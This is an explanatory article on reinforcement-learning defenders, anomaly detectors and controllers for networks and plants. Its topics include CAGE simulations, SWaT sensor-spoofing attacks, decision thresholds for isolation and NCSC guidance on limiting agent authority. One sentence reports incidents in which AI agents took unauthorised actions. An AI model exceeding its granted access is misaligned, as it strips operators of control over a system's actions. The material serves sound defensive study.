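# Deep Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Defence and Cyber-Physical Systems: Safety and Reliability

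## Background: learned detectors, defenders and controllers

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training a neural network rather than from hand-written rules. Learned components include detectors that flag signs of attack in network traffic or sensor readings, defenders that respond to intrusions on a computer network, and controllers that run pumps, valves and other machinery. The defenders, and many of the controllers, are trained with deep reinforcement learning (DRL), in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time.

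Some of these components run in ordinary office networks and others in cyber-physical systems, meaning physical equipment that computers monitor and control, such as a power grid or a water plant. The computers and networks that monitor and control the equipment are called operational technology (OT). Attackers have already reached some of these systems. In January 2024 hackers got into the software of the water system in Muleshoe, Texas, and a tank overflowed, according to GovTech's *Overflowing Water Tank Linked to Russian Cyber Attack*. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced an indictment alleging that a Russian-backed group damaged the controls of public drinking-water systems in several states and spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons. The defendant pleaded not guilty.

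### An office network and a water tank

Much of the research on automated network defence uses one simulated network of 13 machines. It comes from the second CAGE Challenge, one of a series of public competitions for defending agents. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rules. The network supports a factory. Five user machines form one section, three servers and the defender's own machine form another, and behind them are three operational machines and the critical server that the attacker is after.

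The attacker begins with full control ("root access") of one user machine. To take over another machine, it has to find it, list the services running on it, exploit a weakness in one of them and then raise its access to root. Once it controls the critical server, it can start disrupting the factory's operations. At each step, the defender picks one of 145 actions, most of which inspect a particular machine, plant a decoy on it or clean it. The cleaning action *Remove* evicts an attacker who has only ordinary access, but fails against root access. *Restore* works against both, but the defender loses points for using it.

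The water tank is modelled on a real one in the Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) testbed in Singapore. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) describes SWaT as a scaled-down but working plant that makes five gallons of drinking water a minute. Its first tank holds raw water. A sensor reads the level, a motorised valve lets water in, and a pump sends water on to the next stage. *Toward `verifying' a Water Treatment System* (2017) explains that a small industrial computer, the programmable logic controller (PLC), can shut the valve if the level passes a threshold. The PLC can also control whether the pump starts, based on the level in a tank further down the line.

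The tank illustrates most of the terms in NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards agency's handbook on the subject. Its sensor, controller and valve form a control loop. The sensor measures, the controller compares the measurement with a target value (the set point), and an actuator, here the valve or the pump motor, changes the physical process. Operators watch and adjust the loop through a human-machine interface, in practice a screen in a control room, and a database called a historian stores the readings. When sites are far apart, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects their data in one place and sends commands back. Dangerous processes may also have a safety instrumented system, often fully separate from the ordinary controls, which brings the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed limit.

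Researchers have attacked SWaT by intercepting and changing its data packets. One such attack makes the tank's level appear lower than it is. A PLC that follows its rule perfectly will then keep the valve open and overfill the tank.

### What a detector does

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, and training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce some measure of error. For a detector on the tank, the usual choice is prediction error. *Anomaly Detection for Water Treatment System based on Neural Network* (2018) gives a typical recipe. The network trains only on SWaT records from normal operation, so nobody has to supply examples of attacks. It takes in a window of past readings and forecasts a later stretch. At each moment $t$ the detector compares forecast and reality across all $n$ sensors:

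$$M_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| x_i(t) - \hat{x}_i(t) \right|^p$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the reading from sensor $i$ and $\hat{x}_i(t)$ is its forecast. With $p = 2$ this is the mean squared error, and a higher $p$ makes a short, sharp deviation stand out more. The detector raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches a threshold $T$, which the paper sets at the 99th percentile of the errors on the training data.

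In the attack on the level sensor, the valve is open and the pump is off. In the normal records, the level always rises under those conditions, so the neural network forecasts a rise. If the forged reading stays flat, the gap between the forecast and the reading widens until it crosses $T$. The same idea applies to traffic and logins on the office network, where the baseline is the usual pattern of connections and the deviation might be a large transfer at night between two machines that have never exchanged data.

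The score measures how unfamiliar the readings are, which can have many causes. A leaking pipe would set off the tank's detector, just as a hacker would. NIST notes that anomalies found by a related tool, a simulated replica that runs alongside the plant, most often point to a maintenance problem or a failure.

### What an agent does

One reason Kiely and colleagues give for turning to reinforcement learning is that a detector leaves the response to someone else. At each training step on the office network, the agent receives a 52-bit observation, with four bits for each machine that encode its state and any sign of the attacker there. The agent then picks one of the 145 actions. The simulator carries out that action and the attacker's move, then returns a new observation and a reward. From time to time, the training algorithm adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network based on the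 rewards so far. After a fixed number of steps, often 100, the episode ends, the simulator resets everything and the attacker starts again. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained each of their agents on this problem for 2.5 million steps, or 25,000 episodes of 100 steps.

The reward at each step is a single number:

$$r = -0.1\,(h - 1) - v - b - 10\,d$$

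where $h$ is the number of ordinary machines on which the attacker has root access, $v$ the number of servers, $b$ is 1 if the defender used *Restore* and $d$ is 1 if the attacker disrupted the critical server. The formula subtracts one from $h$ because the defender can never dislodge the attacker from its starting machine. Suppose the attacker holds that machine, two more like it and one server, and the defender has just spent its turn on a *Restore*. The reward is $-0.2 - 1 - 1 = -2.2$. The best possible total over an episode is zero.

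Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, write as the tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. The first four parts look like this in the two examples:

| Part | Meaning | Office network | Water tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | possible states | which machines the attacker holds, and with what access | water level, inflow, valve and pump positions |
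| $A$ | possible actions | the 145 defensive actions | valve open or shut, pump on or off |
| $P(s' \mid s, a)$ | probability of each next state $s'$, given state $s$ and action $a$ | whether an exploit works, where the attacker goes next | how fast the tank fills, whether the valve sticks |
| $R$ | reward | the formula above | closeness to the set point, with a large penalty for overflow |

The fifth part, the discount factor $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much later rewards count. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time $t$ is

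$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

The choice of $\gamma$ can change which policy is best. Suppose a *Restore* now incurs a penalty of 1 but prevents a single penalty of 10 twenty steps later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the later penalty is discounted to about 8.2, so the best policy restores. With $\gamma = 0.8$, it is discounted to about 0.12, so the best policy lets the attacker through.

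"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Whether that holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. The tank's level alone is not enough, because how a half-full tank's level changes next depends on whether the valve is open or shut. Often the agent cannot see the whole state. The task is then a partially observable MDP, $(S, A, P, R, \Omega, O, \gamma)$, where $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations and $O(o \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each. The office network is an example, since the true state includes every machine the attacker controls, while the agent sees only 52 bits of evidence. Designers commonly give the agent memory, either by feeding its neural network several recent observations at once or by using a recurrent network that carries information forward from step to step.

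Value-based methods, of which the deep Q-network (DQN) is the best known, estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards. Older Q-learning kept these estimates in a table. Fifty-two bits allow about 4.5 quadrillion patterns, far too many for a table, and McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that a table provides no useful estimate for a state not yet encountered. DQN replaces the table with a neural network. Each step yields a record $(s, a, r, s')$, and training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. States just before the critical server is compromised therefore acquire low values first, followed by the states that lead to them. To keep training stable, DQN trains on random samples of stored past steps and computes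 its targets with an older copy of the network. It also takes a random action some of the time to learn the effects of actions it has not tried.

Policy-gradient methods skip the ranking of actions and adjust the policy itself. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Bates and colleagues count among the most widely used algorithms for this work, the network takes an observation and puts out a probability for each action. The algorithm runs a batch of steps with the current policy and works out, for every action taken, an advantage $\hat{A}$: how much better things went than the average from that situation. A second network usually supplies the average. Training then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. The danger is overreaction, because one lucky batch can wreck a policy that worked, and the wrecked policy then generates the next batch. So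 PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho \hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a good action by more than 20 per cent brings no further gain from that batch. PPO also copes directly with continuous actions such as a pump speed, for which DQN needs a fixed list of speeds.

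Hicks and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 25 specialists, think the hard part of network defence is stating the problem as a reinforcement learning task. They doubt that the choice of algorithm is holding the field back.

### Alerting, advising and acting

The same trained network can have very different amounts of control. At the tank, it might only alert the operator that the level readings look wrong, advise the operator to shut the inlet valve, or shut the valve itself. On the office network, the equivalents are a warning about the critical server, a recommendation to restore it, and an agent that restores it without human supervision.

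CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with counterparts in six other countries. It mainly distinguishes between passive systems, which inform or recommend, and active ones, which directly influence control. A plant can put recommendations through its existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies warn that problems with active systems can escalate before operators notice them, and they advise limiting active control that has no human in the loop.

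A false alert wastes someone's attention, and people who get enough false alerts start to ignore the true ones. Bad advice does harm when a tired operator accepts it, while a bad action does harm immediately.

### Where the usual assumptions fail

Reinforcement learning became known for its results in games, which fit a Markov decision process (MDP) well. Network defence fits poorly because real attackers do not take turns, as Bates and colleagues observe, much of the network is hidden from the defender, and the defender never reaches a final win.

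The hidden state is a bigger obstacle than one might guess from 52 bits. One workstation's disk can hold a terabyte of hidden state, and a stolen password may leave no trace on any machine until someone uses it. The tank's true level also becomes hidden as soon as the sensor drifts or someone forges its reading. Yet McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers that apply DRL to security and found that 20 plainly treated a partially observable task as fully observable, while another 20 had a milder form of the same fault.

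An MDP also assumes that the transition probabilities $P$ do not change over time. In practice, they can change as offices add machines, users change their habits, pumps wear and valves stiffen. NIST puts the usual life of OT equipment at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, so a controller trained on a new pump may still be in use when the pump is worn.

The attacker makes this worse because, to the defender, the attacker is part of $P$. The two active attackers in the office-network challenge follow fixed scripts. One knows the layout and takes the shortest route to the critical server, while the other takes over each section before moving to the next. An agent can become very good against both and still have learned only how to counter those scripts. A human intruder who notices that the defender always restores the same server first can exploit that, and the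 agent then faces a process it never trained on.

An agent that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes, and a plant can't be reset after one the way a simulator can. For much OT, even rebooting a component is unacceptable, and operators have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. The return $G_t$ also counts an overflow as just one more negative number, so enough days of slightly better level control can outweigh it, a trade-off few plant managers would accept.

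### Safety, security and reliability

CISA distinguishes safety from security. Safety means functional safety, which requires that the system does not harm people or property. Security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and the systems that hold it. For learned components, reliability means consistent performance, both from day to day and from one training run to the next. Bates and colleagues measure how far results differ between agents from identical training set-ups. A reliable component can still be unsafe, as when a controller consistently overfills a tank.

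Safety and security can also conflict. Suppose a defending agent at the water plant spots a suspicious login on the operator's control station and cuts the station off from the network. If the login was an intruder's, this shuts the intruder out. But if the tank is close to overflowing, it also takes away the screen from which the operator would have shut the valve. NIST states that "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Its guide recommends strict control of access to OT that does not hinder operators, especially in an emergency. It ranks safety first for OT, followed by availability, integrity and confidentiality, whereas office security programmes typically start with confidentiality.

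## Deciding what to automate and with how much authority

### Defences and controllers already in use

On office networks, the automatic responses now in use follow rules that people wrote. Security teams prepare playbooks, scripts that start when an alert matches a known pattern and then isolate a machine or reinstall its software without waiting for approval. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) report in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that such playbooks already run in production, and that as of November 2026 they knew of no production defender whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. The British military has trialled some learned defenders, but nearly all the other evidence comes from simulators and small test networks, since nobody can train an agent against live intrusions on a working network.

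Physical control is further ahead. The best-documented case is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from liquids that boil at nearly the same temperature. Two valves control the liquid level and the use of heat. Operators set them by hand because the plant's ordinary controllers could not handle changes in the weather. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, used an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) to train an agent to set the valves. FKDPP is a form of reinforcement learning, but not deep reinforcement learning, because it replaces the neural network with kernels, functions that estimate the value of a new state from its similarity to states already visited.

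The agent gained authority in steps. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated interview with the plant's staff, it first learned in a simulator. Operators then read its proposed valve settings and typed them into the control system. Next, the agent moved the valves directly for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. It resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for most of a year before ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. The interview describes it as still in routine use. During the first 35 days, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the agent, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They can stop it whenever they need to and return to the ordinary control system, and the plant also keeps its safety instrumentation.

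Yokogawa (2023) reports that the agent used 40 per cent less steam than manual control and stayed stable while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. These figures come from the seller and its customer, and they don't show how well a better conventional controller would have done. Yokogawa's two accounts also differ on whether the agent was revised after deployment, which matters to anyone hoping to train an agent once and leave it unchanged. The 2023 announcement presents it as a strength that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. The interview describes a new version, revised with data from the plant, which took over in April 2022.

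A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several FKDPP agents jointly control acid gas removal. In this process, a liquid containing amines strips unwanted gases from the raw gas. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that the agents had reached autonomous control of the core process after three phases. They act through the plant's existing control system, so its safety functions still apply. In early results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 per cent and electricity use by about 5 per cent, though the detailed evaluation was still under way.

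Cooling took a similar path from advice to control. Google's data centres first used a system that recommended settings for operators to check and apply. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would change energy use, and the system picks the one that would use the least energy within its safety limits. The local control system checks the choice again before carrying it out, and operators can take back control at any time. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent in live experiments at two other facilities.

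Other uses of DRL on real equipment have been much shorter. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network in a simulator and then let it control the plasma in a Swiss fusion machine. A conventional controller formed the plasma before handing over to the network, which commanded 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. Each experiment on that machine lasts at most a few seconds. On 30 October 2025, a team at the University of Würzburg used a DRL controller to turn InnoCube, a small satellite in orbit, to a chosen orientation. The test lasted about nine minutes.

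The evidence for power grids is thinner. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control*, installed a prototype in the control centre of China's Jiangsu province, where it exchanged data with the grid's management system every five minutes. Their results come from calculations on snapshots of the real grid, not from letting the agent control it.

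In the long-running installations, the agent adjusts a handful of settings, engineers can simulate the process well enough to train on, and an ordinary controller or a trained operator can take over. An office network has playbooks and analysts to fall back on, but its simulators are cruder, and attackers adapt to defeat the agent in a way that a physical process such as distillation does not.

### Choosing a method

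A team that wants to automate a decision can write a playbook, build a planner, train an agent with DRL or use a language model. A playbook takes the least work to build and is the easiest to check, because an engineer can read it and see what it will do. But somebody has to foresee each situation. "If a user machine contacts a known criminal server, isolate it" works well as a playbook. It is much harder to write rules for choosing which of four suspicious servers to restore first, when restoring one gives the attacker time on the other three.

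A planner has an explicit model of what each action does and searches for a good sequence of actions each time it has to decide. In industry, the usual form is model predictive control. For the water tank, the controller would predict the level over the next several minutes under different valve schedules, choose the best schedule, carry out its first move and then plan again. It needs only a simple model, in which the level rises at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the area of the tank. A planner can therefore manage the tank, and DRL would add little. DRL does most of its computing during training, which leaves only a quick pass through a neural network at run time. That speed matters for controlling a plasma, which takes 10,000 commands a second, but much less for a tank that takes minutes to fill.

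DRL is worth considering when decisions affect one another over time, a reasonable simulator exists and simpler methods have failed. The Yokkaichi column met all three conditions, but much of the security literature does not. McFadden and colleagues judged that 17 of the 66 papers they reviewed modelled the security task incorrectly and that another six had similar but smaller errors, partly because some of the tasks were a poor fit for the DRL framework. One simple check is whether the agent's action changes what happens next, as restoring a server does. Labelling one connection as malicious usually has no effect on the next connection, so ordinary training on labelled examples would be simpler. Fifteen of the 66 papers applied DRL to intrusion detection, where a task can easily fail this check.

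Even when a task suits DRL, a hand-written rule can be hard to beat. Rice and colleagues tested one on the fourth CAGE Challenge, in which a team of agents defends a larger network than the 13-machine one. They let the rule override KEEP, one of the two learned defenders that other researchers use for comparison. By KEEP's own criterion, 65.2 per cent of the rule's *Restore* actions were correct, against 45.6 per cent of KEEP's, and the rule recovered more machines. Yet it scored 333 points worse than KEEP. Nearly all of that gap came from the simulator's one-point penalty for every *Restore* command, which applies even when the receiving agent is busy and the command has no effect. When the rule held its commands until the agent was free, the remaining difference was too small to say which did better. Without a hand-written rule for comparison, a team can't tell whether training a DRL defender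 was worthwhile.

Language models, the newest option, can read alerts, tickets and threat reports as text and need no training in a simulator of the particular network. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) put language-model agents and DRL agents on the same teams in the fourth CAGE Challenge. They argue that language models can explain their actions and avoid the burden of DRL training. The two methods' scores are hard to compare. Rice and colleagues examined five published tables of results on this challenge and found that none gave all the details needed to compare its numbers with other results.

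A language-model agent also brings risks that a DRL policy with 145 possible actions does not, because the agent may have access to many commands and credentials. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on such agents in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, each agent should have its own identity and only the access its task requires, and its operators should be able to halt it immediately. The NCSC also warned against relying only on the model's built-in safeguards.

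Much of the limit on a DRL policy's authority comes from its fixed list of actions, so the list deserves as much attention as the algorithm. An agent that can isolate user machines but has no command for the turbine controller cannot directly take the turbine offline, however badly it was trained.

### When isolating a machine is worth the cost

Isolating a machine costs something whether or not an attacker is on it. Call that cost $D$, for disruption. Let $L$ be the loss that isolation would prevent if the machine really is compromised, and $p$ the probability that it is, given the evidence so far. Isolation costs $D$ for certain, while leaving the machine alone costs $pL$ on average. Isolation is therefore the cheaper choice when $D < pL$, which is the same as

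$$p > \frac{D}{L}$$

Suppose that isolating an office laptop costs £20,000 in lost work and technicians' time, and that an intruder who spreads from it would cause £500,000 of damage. The threshold for isolating it is 20,000 / 500,000, or 4 per cent. If isolating a turbine controller forces a shutdown costing £2 million and prevents a loss of £5 million, the threshold is 40 per cent. Isolating the turbine controller requires far stronger evidence, even though the potential loss is ten times as large, because the shutdown is so expensive relative to the loss it prevents.

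A detector's score has to be converted into a probability before it can be used in this rule. Suppose one machine in a thousand is compromised, and a detector flags 90 per cent of compromised machines and 1 per cent of healthy ones. Out of 100,000 machines, it will flag 90 compromised and 999 healthy ones, so a flagged machine has about an 8 per cent chance of being compromised. That is high enough to justify isolating the laptop but far too low for the turbine controller. If a second detector with the same error rates also flags the machine, and its errors are independent of the first's, the probability rises to about 89 per cent, which is enough to isolate either. In practice, two detectors often make the same mistakes. For example, an unusual software update can cause both to flag a healthy machine.

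Isolation may also come too late to prevent the whole loss. If the intruder has already copied half of the data they wanted, isolation saves only half of $L$ and the thresholds double, to 8 per cent for the laptop and 80 per cent for the turbine. If isolating the turbine would prevent less than 40 per cent of the loss, it costs more than it saves even when the intrusion is certain. The rule applies only to losses that an organisation is willing to express in money. If stopping the turbine abruptly could injure someone, the plant's safety requirements take priority over the rule.

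So far the choice has been between acting and doing nothing, but the system can also ask a person. Suppose the person always judges correctly, and let $w$ be the extra damage an intruder does while the system waits for an answer. If the machine is healthy, asking costs only the person's time, which is small enough to ignore here. If it is compromised, the organisation pays for the isolation and for the damage during the wait, $D + w$. The average cost of asking is $p(D + w)$, so acting at once is cheaper than asking when

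$$p > \frac{D}{D + w}$$

If waiting lets an intruder on the laptop do £200,000 of damage, this threshold is 9 per cent. A laptop flagged once, at 8 per cent, is below the threshold and should go to an analyst, but a laptop flagged twice should be disconnected immediately. If waiting costs £1 million at the turbine, the threshold there is 67 per cent.

The result depends heavily on $w$. If the intruder on the laptop can do £480,000 of damage before anyone answers, the threshold falls to 4 per cent, the same as $D/L$, and asking no longer saves anything compared with isolating every laptop above that level. Having several hundred alerts in the queue ahead of the important one has the same effect, even if the intruder isn't especially fast.

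### The case for responding at machine speed

Those who favour automatic response argue that $w$ is rising. When the NCSC set out its plans for Cyber Shield, a national system of automated defence, it said that attackers using AI can already cut reconnaissance and vulnerability searches from weeks to minutes, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. By November 2026 automated attack tools were in wide use. Infosecurity Magazine reports that criminals had adopted frameworks such as ARTEX, which were originally legitimate tools for testing a network's defences with teams of AI agents. The company Infrawatch found 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines. A human analyst who needs twenty minutes per alert is very unlikely to keep up with attacks from many of these tools at once.

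MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) disputes that any of this is new. The WannaCry ransomware spread between computers and networks around the world in 2017 without human direction, reaching an estimated 3 to 16 million machines. Later versions of the Emotet malware searched victims' inboxes for unanswered emails and replied as the victim. Defenders have therefore faced automatic attacks for years. This is a good objection to the claim that speed alone changes everything, but it is weaker when applied to tools that can choose a different way in when the first one fails. WannaCry could not do this because it had only one exploit, for a file-sharing protocol.

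It is less clear how much harm the new tools have done. In September, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November, the NCSC issued guidance in response to a surge in malicious use of the frameworks, and said that attacks using them mostly exploit easy openings such as default passwords, leaked credentials and badly configured systems.

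That weakens the case for giving machines more authority. An organisation can close easy openings in advance, without a machine deciding anything during an attack. The NCSC's eight-point plan consists mainly of such measures, including limiting how many requests an account can make and exposing fewer services to the internet. One measure, planting fake credentials ("honeytokens") where no legitimate user would go, also makes automatic response safer. Someone who uses one is very probably an intruder, so a honeytoken alert can push $p$ past even the turbine's threshold, which an alert about odd traffic rarely could.

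Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, quoted in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, expects human-speed security teams to struggle against machine-speed attacks. He wants defences that can help contain threats at the same speed, but adds that in operational technology the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack.

### When the defence causes the outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update containing new detection rules for Falcon, a program that watches Windows machines for signs of attack. No learned system made the mistake. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new rules needed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing input from memory it was not allowed to access. Because Falcon runs deep inside the operating system, this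 crashed Windows.

Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all those running Windows. The affected machines included computers at airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not fix the machines that could no longer start properly, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

The $D/L$ rule would not have caught this, because it is applied to one machine at a time. Isolating one laptop by mistake costs £20,000 in the example above, so isolating 1,000 costs at least £20 million, and probably more, because the colleagues who would have covered for each other are all offline. A learned defender has the same problem when many sites run copies of one policy. If one copy mistakes an ordinary software update for an attack, all of them will, at about the same time.

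The remedy is to cap the total number of actions as well as limiting each one. An automated defender might have authority to isolate five user machines in an hour and need a person's approval for the sixth. A real worm can infect more than five machines in an hour, so setting the cap means deciding in advance how much of a real outbreak to tolerate in order to limit the disruption from a false alarm. A team releasing a new version of a policy can apply the same idea by installing it at one site and monitoring it there before installing it elsewhere.

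### Rating the risk of a defensive action

In September 2026, the NCSC proposed a broader way of judging such actions in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), a post by Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture. Chismon starts from the premise that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal of success, since an exploit either works or doesn't, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender's tool often gets no such signal, and it acts on the live systems it is supposed to protect. Martin reports that Chismon thinks a defensive mistake that shuts down the company's IT would look much like an attack to some boards, except that after a mistake they have someone to blame.

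The framework rates an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table applies these five criteria to the two running examples and to the CrowdStrike update.

| Factor | Question | Isolating one laptop | Isolating a turbine controller | CrowdStrike's update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many systems does the action touch? | One | One, plus whatever depends on the turbine | Millions |
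| Impact | How badly does it disrupt them? | One person loses the network | The turbine may have to stop | Windows crashes |
| Criticality | How important is the work they support? | Usually low | High | Very high in places, such as hospitals |
| Predictability | How sure is the team of the effect? | Sure, after many repetitions | Unsure, unless the team has tested it on that turbine | Sure, and wrong |
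| Reversibility | How easily can the team undo it? | Reconnect it in minutes | Restarting may take hours or longer | Often by hand, one machine at a time |

$D$ already includes impact and criticality. The other factors deal with errors in estimating $D$, which is what went wrong with the CrowdStrike update. A rough estimate is enough for an action that a team can undo in a minute, because a mistake does little harm, but an action that takes days to undo needs an estimate that is correct before the team acts.

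The framework favours a cautious start. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the lowest-risk actions are often those that advise a person without changing the system, and Chismon suggests beginning with work such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* describes a similar order in the plan for Cyber Shield, where AI systems first look for vulnerabilities and threats, then make automated repairs, and only later detect and contain breaches. The programme lasts five years, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

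Others would hand over routine actions sooner. Jacob Krell of the consultancy Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, proposes that organisations approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance. Each class would need a clear owner for the affected machines and a tested way of undoing the action. Changes with broad or uncertain effects would still need a person's approval. On the office network, isolating a user machine would probably qualify for advance approval, but restoring the critical server would not. At the water plant, an agent might be pre-approved to block a new outside connection to the historian, the database of past readings, but not to cut off the operator's control station.

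A middle course between approving every action and approving a whole class of actions is to let the agent act while a person watches and can stop it. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, reports that the NCSC's August advice distinguishes a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop, with stronger controls as the agent gains freedom. Yokkaichi's operators are on the loop, which works for a distillation column because the liquid level drifts slowly enough for someone to notice and step in. It works less well for an agent that isolates forty machines in two seconds, because the person can do little except reconnect them afterwards.

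All of these schemes depend on knowing which actions are low-risk, which Chismon regards as an unsolved problem. For example, blocking a network route that appears unused could disrupt a payroll system that uses it once a month. ITPro reports that Chismon asks whether AI could analyse traffic logs to prove that an organisation knows every route by which its clients connect, and whether it could take a program apart to identify every network call the program could ever make. With a complete list of those calls, a defender could block everything else the program tries to send and be confident of breaking nothing.

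## Building the simulator in which an agent learns

Agents train in simulators because their mistakes would do too much harm on a working network, and because simulators run much faster. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) trained a defender on eight virtual machines running real software, where each step took five seconds and a 100-step episode about eight minutes. At that pace, the 25,000 episodes that Bates and colleagues gave each of their agents would take about 145 days. MiniCAGE, a stripped-down version of the office-network simulator, can run 100 copies of the network at once on a single processor. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) measured it at about 950 times the speed of the original.

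Du and Kiekintveld's network is emulated. Vyas, Hannay and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Cyber Defence*, define an emulated network as a group of virtual machines, and a simulated network as code that moves from one state to another. Du and Kiekintveld trained their agent for three days on eight copies of their network, which allows at most about 4,100 episodes. The agent used those episodes to learn its own model of how the network behaves, then did most of its practice inside that model, which served as a simulator learned from data. Against a cautious attacker, it ended with an average loss of 48 per episode, compared with 102 for the better of two agents that learned without a model.

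### The virtualisation gap

Hicks and colleagues divide the simulator-to-real gap in two. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including its machines, users and attackers. The modelling gap arises when a designer turns a network into the time steps, observations, actions and rewards that reinforcement learning needs. Training on a live network would remove the virtualisation gap but not the modelling gap.

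Bugs can make simulated machines behave wrongly. In the original simulator for the second CAGE Challenge, Emerson and colleagues found that only some kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine. An agent trained in that simulator can learn to treat the other kinds as harmless.

A simulator can also be too easy. McFadden and colleagues trained agents to find SQL injection flaws, where a website passes a visitor's input to its database as a command. Many sites sanitise the input first, which makes the flaw harder to exploit. Agents trained only on unsanitised sites found 29.8 per cent of the flaws in sanitised ones, compared with 41.1 per cent for agents trained on both. Both groups found about 89 per cent of the flaws in unsanitised sites, so testing only on those sites would not have revealed the difference.

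If a simulator has no ordinary users, all the suspicious activity in it comes from the attacker. The agent then learns that it can block anything unusual at little risk, and on a real network it blocks legitimate traffic. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. They trained defenders in a simulator and ran them on an emulated network of 37 machines under automated attack, with and without simulated staff who sent emails and opened files. The defenders could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network, with a penalty that depended on the machine's importance.

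Against an attacker heading straight for the payroll server, the cost of defensive actions by an agent trained with perfectly accurate alerts rose from 5,491 without staff to 11,770 with them. For an agent trained with 1 per cent false alerts and 1 per cent missed ones, it rose from 1,541 to 4,157. Training with noise helped a great deal, but with staff present, doing nothing would have had a lower cost than using either agent against this attacker. The noise-trained agent did better than doing nothing against an attacker that roamed more widely and took over more machines.

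If a simulated attacker is too predictable, defenders trained against it in effect learn to expect the same behaviour from every attacker. McFadden and colleagues trained defenders in MiniCAGE against an attacker that takes the shortest route to the critical server. These defenders averaged −19.0 against that attacker but −104.1 against one that takes over each section in turn. Defenders trained against a mixture of attackers averaged −40.2 and −79.2 respectively, which is worse against the first attacker but better against the second.

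### The modelling gap

Timing is easy to get wrong because reinforcement learning proceeds in steps, while real networks run continuously. Restoring a real server may take minutes, during which the attacker keeps working. If the simulator counts a restoration as one step, the agent learns that it will finish before the attacker's next move. The order of moves also matters. In MiniCAGE, defenders trained to move before the attacker scored −17.2 on average, but their average fell to −72.7 when McFadden and colleagues let the attacker move first. The reverse change had much less effect on defenders trained to move second, whose average fell from −15.8 to −21.0.

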